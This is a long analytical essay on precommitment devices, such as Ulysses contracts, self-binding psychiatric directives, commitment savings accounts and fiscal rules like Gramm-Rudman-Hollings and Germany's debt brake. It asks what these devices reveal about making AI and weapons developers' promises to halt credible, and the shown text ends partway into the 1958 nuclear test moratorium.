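# Ulysses contracts, sunset clauses and outside stopping authority as precommitments to halt hazardous development

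## Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

A precommitment is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, so that a present decision holds. People precommit when they put savings where they cannot easily reach them. Precommitment can also apply to hazardous work, such as weapons research or building very capable AI systems. Those in charge of such work often say they will halt if the danger grows too large or the reason for the work disappears, and several arrangements are meant to make that promise harder to break. Under a Ulysses contract, someone who expects to want to break a precommitment asks others to hold them to it. A sunset clause ends a law, power or permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. Outside stopping authority lets a body other than the developer decide whether to halt the work.

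### Two statements of readiness to stop

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one. He explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he thought only the threat of retaliation in kind could then prevent its use. He reached Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. He soon saw the scale of the American effort and concluded that Germany was unlikely to match it, but he stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. Towards the end of the year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he resigned.

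Holdren, in the obituary *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat (1985), *Leaving the bomb project*, published four decades after he left, reports that many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. The reason they most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. Others, Rotblat reports, had come to think that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should end but feared for their careers.

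An outsider in December 1944 could have checked almost nothing about Rotblat's departure. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell no one why he was going, so the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The fact that moved him, that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, was also secret. Alsos, an American intelligence operation, had gathered the evidence in Strasbourg, as The New York Review of Books recounts. His motive is still open to dispute. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) passes on the view of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British pushed him out. They were quarrelling over French scientists with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and it suited them to remove non-British members from their delegation. Rotblat himself was unsure what he would do a second time, writing, "I cannot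 guarantee that I would not behave in the same way."

The second statement, from November 2026, is by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a frontier AI developer (a company whose AI models are among the most capable that exist). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued against a general pause, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and added in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

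An outsider has even less to check here. The condition is a belief held inside a company, and the sentence doesn't specify whose belief counts, what evidence would change it, or what would stop. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Deployment is the release of a finished model for use by customers or by the company's own staff. A company could halt either one and continue the other. Amodei also gave two other reasons not to pause, the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states might build it first, and both would still apply after a loss of confidence in safety. Similarly, at Los Alamos, the war with Japan replaced the German threat as the reason for the work.

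None of this makes the statement insincere. A perfectly honest promise to stop can fail too, and economists worked out why in the 1950s.

### Plans that change when the moment comes

Time inconsistency is the name for a plan that its maker judges best in advance but no longer judges best when the moment to carry it out arrives. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave it a mathematical form. He imagined a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. Seen from date τ, the value of a plan C is

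Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

Here u is the satisfaction that the plan yields at date t, and λ is the weight the person gives it, which depends on how far away t is. As the days pass, τ moves forward, and the weight on each future date changes as that date gets closer. Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering will confirm the original plan only if λ has the form kᵗ, meaning that each extra day of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. Otherwise, the person will generally depart from the plan.

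In *“Eyes open” self-control*, Ainslie describes how a person can temporarily come to prefer an option that is worse by their usual standards, without any new information about its value. The absence of new information matters a good deal for hazardous work, because a developer who goes back on a promise can nearly always point to something new.

Suppose that continuing a project gives the developer an immediate gain of 6 and a later loss of 10, that stopping is worth 0, and that the developer counts anything in the future at half its value. Well before the decision, both the gain and the loss are in the future, so continuing is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. The developer plans to stop and can say so in good faith. When the time comes to decide, the gain is immediate and only the loss is halved, so continuing is worth 6 − 5 = +1 and the developer continues.

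Any immediate penalty above 1 is enough to make the developer keep to its plan to stop. A later penalty must exceed 2, because the developer will also count it at half its value. Before the time comes to stop, the developer should want to be bound. It expects to lose 2 through its own later conduct, so it would give up as much as 2 today for a device that makes it stop.

Impatience alone does not produce the reversal. Suppose a developer halves the value of everything for each period of delay. When the gain is one period away and the cost is two, continuing is worth 3 − 2.5 = +0.5 to it, and at the moment of choice continuing is worth +1. This developer is just as short-sighted about the harm, but it plans to continue and then does, so an honest forecast of its conduct would come true.

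Strotz saw two sensible responses for people who know they may not follow their own plans. They can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their future selves. Or they can choose the best plan that they will actually follow, which for a developer might mean never starting a project it could not later bring itself to halt. He also noticed that people like to put off austerity, as when they make resolutions that take effect next month. A pledge to stop at some future level of danger is attractive for the same reason, because it requires no immediate sacrifice.

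### Ulysses and the house buyer

Strotz began his paper with lines from the *Odyssey*, and the story has given this kind of precommitment its name. Ulysses, sailing home from Troy, must pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and live. In LibreTexts' *Book XII*, the sorceress Circe gives him a plan whose parts serve different purposes.

In the translation on Perseus, a digital library of classical texts, Ulysses has his men bind him upright to a crosspiece halfway up the mast, so tightly that he cannot break away. He orders them to bind him more tightly still if he begs for release. The crew, who must row, steer and control the ropes, have wax in their ears, so they never hear the Sirens' song and never come to want what he wants. Without the wax the mast would have been useless, since the men controlling the ropes would have heard the song too. As Dickinson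 College Commentaries describes the scene, Ulysses strains to get free and signals with his eyebrows, and the crew tighten the ropes until the ship is out of range.

A developer that promises to stop usually has to convince other people, which Ulysses did not. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) examined how people bind themselves to change what someone else expects. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 should he pay more, going even one dollar over the limit would leave him worse off than walking away. The bet makes his claim true, and he need only show it to the seller.

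The same reasoning explains why Schelling counts the right to be sued as a legal privilege of corporations. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because others would have little reason to rely on its promises. A developer that wants others to rely on its promise to stop faces much the same problem.

### Promises made only for the trust they earn

The developer described so far intends to stop when it makes the promise. Another kind never intends to stop, and makes the promise because it attracts staff, investors or lenient treatment from regulators. In the example above, suppose the later loss to this developer is 4 instead of 10, perhaps because most of the harm would fall on other people. Continuing is then worth 0.5 × (6 − 4) = +1 in advance and 6 − 2 = +4 at the moment of choice. This developer prefers to continue at both times, so its preferences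 are not time-inconsistent, but its announcement may be identical to the honest developer's.

The honest developer would pay to be bound, while the insincere one would lose 1 by it and so will tend to prefer a non-binding promise. This test is imperfect, because the insincere developer will also sign if being trusted is worth more than 1, though its sincerity matters less once it has signed. An immediate penalty above 4 would stop either developer. A penalty of 1.5 would be more than enough for the honest developer but would not stop the insincere one. An outsider who cannot tell which kind of developer it is facing therefore has to set the penalty high enough to stop the insincere one.

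Reputation can supply some of that penalty. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, so the company might lose people it wants if it visibly broke a commitment. The chance to attract recruits this way also gives any developer a motive to sound responsible. According to Schelling, a party can stake its reputation only if others can see both the original commitment and what came of it. Rotblat's departure would not have met that condition for forty years.

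### The four parts of a stopping device

Any arrangement meant to ensure a future halt can be called a stopping device. It has a trigger, a holder, a restraint and a release rule, and a weakness in any one can make the others ineffective.

The trigger is the condition that is supposed to start the halt. AI developers often use a capability threshold, a level of measured or estimated ability at which a company's published safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A trigger fails when nobody can tell whether it has been met. Schelling gives an example from 1950, when the American agency running Marshall Plan aid to Europe announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was hard to take seriously. He advised tying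 commitments to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones.

A person or body, the holder, must then decide whether the trigger has been met. The most obvious problem arises when the holder gains from continuing, as a developer judging its own case does. Moving the decision outside helps only if the outsider is willing to make it and knows enough to do so. Schelling observed that when limits are vague, the party who should impose a penalty and the party who should suffer it will both look for a way to avoid an unpleasant scene. Relevant information can also be withheld. In a comment beneath Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris writes that Groves tried to limit how many scientists learned of the German failure, to keep them working.

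A restraint that enforces the halt, or penalizes ignoring it, may be too weak by the time it is needed. A fine that looked severe when the company was small can become an ordinary business expense. If the developer in the first example accepts a penalty of 2, more than the 1 it needs, and the immediate gain from continuing then grows from 6 to 9, it still plans in advance to stop, since 0.5 × (9 − 10) is −0.5. But when the choice arrives, continuing is worth 9 − 5 − 2 = +2, so the developer continues despite the penalty.

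The last element is the release rule, which settles who may end, suspend or rewrite the commitment, and how. It fails when the bound party can buy or argue its way out. Suppose a developer would gain 1 by continuing but would owe a third party a penalty of 3. The developer should then stop, and the third party should receive nothing. But if the developer pays the third party 0.5 for a waiver and continues, each ends up 0.5 better off. Schelling saw this weakness in his own example of a house buyer's bet, and suggested spreading such bets among so many people that gathering them all to renegotiate would cost too much. He also describes negotiators who escape a commitment by reinterpreting what it meant.

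A rule with no exit also has a drawback, because circumstances change. Strotz thought people seldom precommit because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and he pointed out that they will also pay to keep their options open. Ulysses could give strict orders because he knew the danger would end once the ship was out of earshot, but developers of a new technology rarely know in advance at what point the danger will end.

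## Ulysses contracts and the authority of an earlier decision

When Ulysses struggles at the mast, his crew have two conflicting orders from the same captain, and they follow the older one. Captains can normally change their orders, so the crew need a reason to keep following the first. Anyone who tries to hold a developer to an old promise to stop will also need a reason. By then the people running the company will be explaining, perhaps sincerely, why the promise was a mistake.

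### What makes a Ulysses contract unusual

A Ulysses contract gives another person the power to stop its maker from breaking it and tells that person in advance to ignore any later request for release. The most literal version is the self-binding directive in psychiatry, in which a patient consents ahead of time to hospital admission or treatment that they expect to refuse during a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that the patient and a representative of the treatment team both sign the directive, and that the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

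A plan is much weaker than a Ulysses contract, since whoever made it can drop it without asking anyone. A threat can bind as tightly as a Ulysses contract but has a different purpose. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, the political theorist Elster (2003) distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment. A threat is strategic because it works by changing what somebody else does, and a state that threatens to retaliate hopes it will never have to. Ulysses's precommitment was non-strategic, because he was not trying to influence the Sirens.

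Promises and ordinary contracts come closer. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) gives the example of someone who has promised to pick up a friend and so cannot spend the afternoon reading, even if they later decide that reading would be better. The friend can release them, though, just as two companies with a supply contract can agree to cancel it. This does little harm, because the person who grants the release is normally the one who would lose by it. Under a Ulysses contract, the person being protected is also the one asking to be released, so the ordinary rule would let Ulysses release himself.

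The philosopher Parfit (1973) wrote in *Later selves and moral principles* that most people believe someone of sound mind can always release another person from a commitment made to them, whatever the commitment says. On this view, adding the words "even if I beg you" changes nothing. Parfit made an exception for cases in which something clouds judgement. If a smoker has asked a friend never to give them cigarettes, the friend can refuse when the smoker begs, because addiction distorts the smoker's judgement. He treated extreme pain, extreme stress and Ulysses' temptation in the same way.

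### The argument for enforcing one

The usual case for following the earlier instruction builds on those exceptions:

1. When the time comes, the person's judgement will be distorted.
2. The person can foresee this while still thinking clearly.
3. Other people can recognise the distortion when it occurs.

If all of this is true, the earlier decision is the better guide to what the person wants, and others should act on it.

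Many people with bipolar disorder, an illness with episodes of mania and depression, accept this argument in their own case. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey that a British charity sent to its mailing list of 20,134 people. Of 932 respondents with the disorder, 719 (77 per cent) thought it a good idea for a care plan to hold even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 463 supporters who gave usable written reasons, 89 per cent mentioned distorted thinking when unwell. Only 5.6 per cent of those contacted completed a questionnaire, so support among patients in general could be quite different.

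Of the 65 respondents who opposed the contracts and gave reasons, 26 said their thinking when unwell could still be valid. One described mania as a happy, productive state in which life moved forward, and expected psychiatrists to see it only as destructive. This objection is strongest when the later self is legally competent, and *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that advocates usually want the contracts to hold even then.

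If the later self has learned something, the claim that its judgment is distorted may be false. A promise about a technology that nobody has built yet is partly a guess. Suppose a developer promises to stop at a certain level of ability because it expects models at that level to be uncontrollable, and later research shows that they are easy to control. The leaders who want to continue then know more than the leaders who made the promise, and enforcing it would mean following the less informed decision. Those who want to continue may also be under heavy commercial pressure to do so.

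Foresight is easier for patients than for developers. Of the people who gave Gergel and colleagues usable reasons, 62 per cent had been in hospital for their mental health at least once, and many drew on earlier episodes to predict what they would be like in the next one. A developer approaching a dangerous capability for the first time has no such experience. It can predict that investors will want returns and that rivals will be close behind, but not what it will discover, since predicting a discovery would mean already knowing it. At most, it can settle in advance what kind of evidence would justify a release and who should judge that evidence.

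Distortion is hard to recognise from outside, even for people who know the patient well. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed people in the Netherlands who had legally enforceable directives or had treated patients with them. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to tell normal excitement from early mania. Another patient recalled that her sister had phoned to warn that she was becoming ill. The professionals had seen her the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear that her sister was right.

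An added problem with developers is that the merely tempted will claim to have learned something important, just as the informed will, so the claim is worthless as evidence. Suppose that 100 developers ask for release, of whom 10 are informed and 90 are merely tempted. If the holder runs a review that 80 per cent of the informed developers and 20 per cent of the tempted ones pass, it will release 8 informed developers and 18 tempted ones, so fewer than a third of the releases will be deserved. To do better, the holder needs evidence that a tempted developer would struggle to produce.

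### The Russian idealist

Sometimes a person's values change while their judgement stays clear. Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

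In middle age he does ask. He is sane, so under the ordinary rule he can release her from her promise. Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it differently. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's identity over time consists only in continuities of body and mind, including links of memory, intention and character, and these are matters of degree. Once the links are weak enough, she may regard the cynical man as a later self of the young man she married, and think that only the young man, who is no longer there, could release her from the promise she made to him.

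The Complex View also makes promises less binding on the people who make them. If the older man is too different to exercise the young man's power of release, he may also be too different to owe what the young man promised, and Parfit accepts that the view gives some support to the idea that a changed person starts with a clean slate. The Russian's arrangement avoids this problem because the land will go to the peasants unless his wife intervenes, whether or not he keeps his word.

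Siding with the young man is easy here because the older one has only grown cynical. If he had instead learned that moneylenders would seize the land from the peasants within a year, a wife loyal to the young man would have good reason to revoke the document, because the young man wanted the peasants to have the land. She can distinguish a change of information from a change of values by asking what the young man would have decided had he known. This test is much less reliable when her husband is her only source for the story about the moneylenders.

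### A promise that pays before it falls due

A promise can also fail when the person's values and information stay the same. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money arrives tomorrow morning. The person is then free not to drink the toxin.

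When the afternoon comes, drinking the toxin cannot affect the payment, so the person will have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. They can foresee this at midnight, which makes it very hard to form the intention. Kavka concluded that reasons for action limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

A developer that promises to stop may likewise receive most of the promise's rewards before it has to stop, and stopping will not bring them again. Leaders who foresee this may be unable to sincerely intend to stop, even if the intention would benefit them. The comparison is imperfect because the danger itself gives a developer a reason to stop, and staff who feel betrayed can leave if it does not. It fits best where leaders expect rivals to continue regardless and think that halting alone would achieve very little.

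Kavka's characters realise that the person could make a promise to somebody who would refuse to release them from it, or sign a legal agreement to give everything they own to their least favourite political party if they didn't drink. Either would give them a reason to drink when the afternoon came, and so make the intention possible. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, but a developer is usually free to make them.

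### When a group binds itself

Parfit compared persons with nations, whose survival also consists in continuities that can weaken. The comparison fits companies at least as well. Leaders retire, investors sell their shares and staff move on, while the company, as a legal entity, keeps its debts and contracts.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain how a democratic people might impose a constitution on itself. Spinoza, as Elster notes, had already compared political with individual precommitment, giving the example of Persian kings who had no power to repeal established laws. But by the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had come to think that groups that claim to bind themselves are often binding others. The majority that writes a constitution may be restraining a minority, or people who are not yet born. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and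 the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people today. In a later essay, *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster considers whether legislatures that create constitutions might be binding others to increase their own freedom of action.

*Constitutions and Constitutionalism* makes a more basic objection. A people cannot decide anything together until some rule settles how to make collective choices, so it has no prior will with which to bind itself. A company's will similarly depends on who has votes and how its charter counts them. Suppose the founders who control an AI company adopt a rule that it can abandon its stopping commitment only with an outside body's consent. Investors who later buy control will be bound by a restraint chosen by people who may have sold their shares and left. If the rule was public, these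 investors have less reason to complain than citizens born under an old constitution. But they did not adopt the rule themselves, so nobody can defend it as respect for their own earlier judgement.

Turnover can also leave fewer people who want the halt. A company can replace the people who made its promise, which Ulysses could not do because he had given the order himself. Others may leave on their own, as Rotblat left Los Alamos, and those who remain will tend to be more willing to continue. The founders' motives can also be mixed, since a safety rule that investors cannot remove helps the founders keep control.

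People exposed to the hazard may not care whether the founders are binding themselves or their successors, provided that the rule works, but binding successors needs a different defence. A patient's directive rests on the patient's own consent, whereas a rule that restrains later owners has to rest mainly on the protection of other people. That defence does not require the later owners to be confused or tempted, so outsiders do not have to make a difficult judgement about the owners' state of mind.

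### Locked savings and smokers' deposits

Economists have tested whether people will bind themselves and whether doing so helps. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a 2003 experiment with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The researchers offered a randomly chosen half of a group of clients an account that locked deposits until a date or savings target the client chose. A quarter received a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts, and the rest received nothing. The locked account paid the same 4 per cent interest as a normal one, so the lock was its only attraction.

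Of the 710 clients offered an account, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed impatience about the present and patience about the future were 15.8 percentage points more likely to accept, which suggests that some people recognised the problem in themselves. The difference for men was small and statistically insignificant.

After twelve months, average savings in the group assigned to the offer, including clients who declined it, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the group that received nothing. The difference was equal to 81 per cent of what clients had held beforehand. The estimate is imprecise because it was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and average savings did not differ significantly from those in the group that received only the encouraging visit. The evidence on how many clients saved more is firmer. Clients assigned to the offer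 were about 10 percentage points more likely to increase their savings by over a fifth than those who received nothing, and 6 points more likely than those who received only the visit.

Half of the accounts never held more than the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. The contract restricted withdrawals but did not require further deposits, so a client could sign it and give up almost nothing. A company can likewise give up little by promising to stop at a point it doesn't expect to reach.

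The account also had well-designed exits. A client could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but needed a hospital bill, a death certificate or papers from a local official. Each document came from a third party, so a client who merely wanted the money would have found it hard to get one. Nobody used these exits in the first six months. Ashraf and colleagues did notice that clients who had chosen a target amount could get around the release rule by borrowing the missing sum for five minutes to reach the target, then withdrawing everything, although there was no sign that anyone did.

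Smokers were even less willing to sign. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account into which they would deposit money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a chemical the body makes from nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 per cent accepted. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass at six months, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer made no difference to those who declined it, it raised the pass rate among those who signed by roughly 27 percentage points. Karlan and Zinman disclosed that Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts online and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

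People who do sign may choose a restraint that is too weak. *When Commitment Fails*, a study by the economist Anett John, tested a Philippine savings account that required regular instalments and let clients set their own penalty for defaulting. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of those who took the account defaulted and lost money. The problem was worst among people who knew they lacked self-control but underestimated how much.

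### Self-binding directives in use

The Netherlands has provided for self-binding directives in law since 2008 and revised the rules in 2020. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* explains that before ordering compulsory care, a Dutch judge normally has to find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of harm, and that the care is proportionate. A directive allows treatment to begin before the danger becomes serious. Yet van Melle and colleagues report that very few patients have completed a directive and that clinicians rarely use one to provide compulsory care.

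They interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert, who described several failures in practice. One patient had asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that she had a directive. In another case everyone, including the court, agreed that compulsory care should start, but authorisation took longer than the three days it should have taken at most. The care started too late, even though the holder had recognised the trigger in time.

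Most of those interviewed still approved of the directives. Patients felt they kept some control over their care, and the policy expert said that simply having a directive sometimes kept a patient in voluntary treatment. The researchers warn that people who have signed directives, or helped to write them, are likely to favour them.

There is better evidence for ordinary psychiatric directives, which record a patient's wishes without binding the patient. A randomised trial of 394 adults, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, found significantly fewer compulsory admissions among patients whom peer workers had helped to write a directive. The trial could not measure the added effect of making a directive binding, but it shows that writing down decisions in advance, with help, can be useful even when patients remain free to change their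 minds.

### From individuals to companies

Most people who were offered a binding commitment in these experiments declined it. Presumably some did not want to change, while others did not foresee a lapse or wanted to keep their money available. A developer's refusal to bind itself is therefore only weak evidence that it is insincere about stopping, even though an honest developer that understood its own future conduct would want a binding commitment.

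Low take-up matters more for hazardous technology than for smoking. A smoker who quits is healthier even if every other smoker keeps smoking. But if one of ten developers binds itself and any of the other nine could cause the same disaster, the danger has barely fallen.

The size of the effects in these experiments is no guide to how companies would behave. The clients committed small sums for months, while a company that halts may give up billions and lose its position to a rival. The researchers could check a bank balance or test a urine sample, but assessors may disagree about whether an AI model has become dangerous. The bank also had little reason to help clients escape their commitments, and they had no practical way to pay it to do so. A developer's investors, suppliers and customers mostly gain when work continues, so few of the parties closest to it would be suited to holding it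 to a commitment to halt.

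## How self-imposed limits fared in public finance, nuclear testing and biology

Governments resemble AI developers more closely than savers or smokers do. They have rivals and large sums at stake, and when they limit themselves, they normally keep the power to repeal the limit. Scientists who agree to postpone a risky experiment are in much the same position. Some of these limits have lasted for decades, while others were abandoned the first time they required a large sacrifice.

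### The American deficit targets

Deficits are a natural subject for precommitment, because voters enjoy the spending now and somebody pays the debt later. The American federal deficit reached $212 billion in the 1985 fiscal year, and that December Congress tried to bind itself with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. As the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains, Congress set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. In most years, a forecast deficit more than $10 billion above the maximum triggered a sequester, which required the President to cancel enough spending to close the gap, with half the cuts falling on defence.

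Congress gave the job of setting the cuts to the Comptroller General, who headed its auditing body, the General Accounting Office. Each August he reviewed a joint forecast by the White House and congressional budget offices, then told the President how much to cut. The rules allowed Congress to suspend the procedure in a war or recession, and Congress could also override it with a new law at any time.

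Senator Phil Gramm later testified that he and his co-authors never wanted the automatic spending cuts in the 1985 Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act to happen and meant the threat of them to force a compromise. Congress weakened that threat from the start by exempting Social Security, Medicaid and many other programmes, which gave their defenders less reason to bargain. The government could also appear to comply by delaying payments or selling assets, because compliance was judged by a forecast made at a single point in time.

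The Comptroller General kept this role for seven months, until the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that he could not constitutionally hold it. Only Congress could remove him from office, and the Court reasoned that Congress may not keep that power over an official who does executive work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Deficit-Law Provision Voided*. The ruling protected the separation of powers, but the arrangement also had a practical weakness, because the man who judged Congress's deficits depended on Congress for his job.

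Congress had expected a legal challenge and written a fallback into the act, which is described in the opinion (text on FindLaw). The forecast would go instead to a joint committee of Congress, which would propose the cuts. These would take effect only if Congress and the President enacted them, so legislators could avoid the cuts by not voting for them.

In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts and gave the President's budget director authority to trigger them. It also loosened the targets, raising the maximum deficit from $108 billion to $144 billion for 1988 and from $36 billion to $100 billion for 1990. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, cuts for 1988 took effect briefly before Congress rescinded them, and the new target for 1989 was so loose that Congress could meet it with very little effort. Automatic cuts went ahead for three fiscal years in all, according to another Congressional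 Research Service report, but the deficits in those years exceeded their targets by about $60 billion on average.

By autumn 1990 the budget director was forecasting a deficit of $147.3 billion against a target of $64 billion. Closing the gap would have required cutting eligible defence programmes by 34.7 per cent and other eligible programmes by 31.6 per cent. Faced with these cuts, President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years and replaced the old targets with the Budget Enforcement Act.

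The 1990 act had a better trigger. Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, a recession could push the deficit over the limit through no fault of Congress. The new act capped the spending that Congress votes each year and required it to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits, so only Congress's own decisions could break the rules. Congress extended the rules twice, and they lasted until December 2002, when it set the accumulated balance to zero to prevent cuts in 2003. By then, several years of budget surpluses had removed much of the original reason for the rules.

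An AI developer faces a similar choice of trigger. Outsiders can more easily judge whether it has kept a promise not to start a training run above a certain size than a promise to halt if its models become dangerous, but a size limit may track the danger less well.

### The European deficit rules

Countries that share the euro can harm one another by borrowing too much, so in 1997 EU governments adopted the Stability and Growth Pact, largely on Germany's initiative. The main trigger for enforcement is a deficit above 3 per cent of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors the figures and makes recommendations, but the Council, where member governments' ministers vote, has the power to enforce the limit. Under the original rules, a euro country that kept failing to act could be required to lodge an interest-free deposit, which would become a fine if the country still had not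 corrected its deficit two years later.

*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) describes how the pact's deficit procedure broke down just before it could lead to its first sanctions. The Council found an excessive deficit in Germany in January 2003 and in France that June. By November the Commission had concluded that France had taken no effective action and that Germany's measures were inadequate. It asked the Council to give both countries formal notice, the last step before a penalty.

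Ministers voted on 25 November but did not reach the required two-thirds majority. France and Germany could not vote on giving notice to themselves, but each could vote on the other's case. Dutzler and Hable blame the result on mutual support between governments already in breach and governments that expected to be. The ministers then adopted "conclusions" that suspended both procedures for as long as the two countries kept the promises they had made.

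Those promises differed little from the Commission's demands. The 2005 deadline was the same, and France promised to cut its deficit by 0.8 per cent of GDP instead of 1 per cent. Dutzler and Hable therefore conclude that the majority mainly wanted to avoid the impending sanctions.

The Commission sued in the European Court of Justice. The *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council could not invent its own grounds for a suspension or change its recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But the court refused to review the failed vote, reasoning that a vote without the required majority is not a decision. Ministers who want to spare a colleague can therefore do so within the rules by failing to agree. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the Council still had the final say on fines.

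EU governments revised the Stability and Growth Pact in 2005 to take more account of the economic cycle, and have revised it several times since. The *Compliance Tracker*, kept by the European Fiscal Board's secretariat, compares each country's figures with four rules on deficits, debt, spending and the underlying budget balance, without accounting for the legal exceptions. Between 1998 and 2021, countries complied in slightly more than half of all cases. The rate was two-thirds or higher in Sweden, Denmark and Estonia, and one-third or lower in France, Italy, Greece and Portugal.

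Governments also learned how large a shortfall officials would overlook. After a reform in 2011, officials tolerated shortfalls of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP on two of the rules, and the average shortfall then drifted towards that figure. Countries that had an independent budget watchdog before 2011 complied about 20 percentage points more often than the others. This difference may be due as much to the countries as to the watchdogs, because a government that cares about balanced budgets is more likely to create a watchdog.

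Even full compliance with fiscal rules can give a misleading picture of a country's finances. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80 per cent of EU countries met the deficit and debt rules, largely because the economy was booming, but their underlying budgets were much weaker than this suggested.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany put a stricter limit, the debt brake, in its constitution in 2009. Since 2016 it has restricted the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the economic cycle) to 0.35 per cent of GDP, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2025). From 2020 it barred the federal states from net new borrowing. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency, as it did during the pandemic, but changing it requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

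Germany's Federal Constitutional Court could also enforce the debt brake from outside the government. In November 2023 it struck down an attempt to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The governing coalition could not agree on how to manage without the money, and it eventually collapsed over disagreement about the brake.

During the campaign for Germany's February 2025 election, Friedrich Merz attacked his opponents for wanting more debt-financed investment, according to Eunews. Within weeks of winning, he proposed a large exemption from the debt brake, Germany's limit on government borrowing. The outgoing parliament approved it on 18 March by 513 votes to 207, according to Invezz's *Germany's debt brake snaps* (2025), a week before the new one first met. Defence spending now counts towards the limit only up to 1 per cent of GDP, as the law firm Noerr explains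 in *Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending*. The amendment also created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects outside the limit, and allowed the states to borrow again.

It is hard to say whether this was a broken promise or a sensible response to new facts. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the people who wrote the debt brake in 2009 had not foreseen, had changed how much Germany needed to spend on defence. But the infrastructure fund addressed a need that critics had pointed out for years, and the defence exemption has no upper limit.

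Germany has since found the exemption hard to reverse. A fifteen-member commission split into three camps in 2026 and could not agree on a reform, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Reform der Schuldenbremse*. Most members wanted to bring defence back under the limit eventually, which would reduce federal borrowing by more than €100 billion a year, against tax revenue of a little over €400 billion. Removing the exemption requires the same two-thirds majority that made the limit hard to change for sixteen years. The government and the Greens together no longer have that many seats, according to *Atmende Schuldenbremse* in the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit.

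### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a ban on nuclear tests could be supervised. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, welcomed the finding, especially because the Soviet experts shared it. He offered to suspend American tests for a year, starting when negotiations opened on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did the same.

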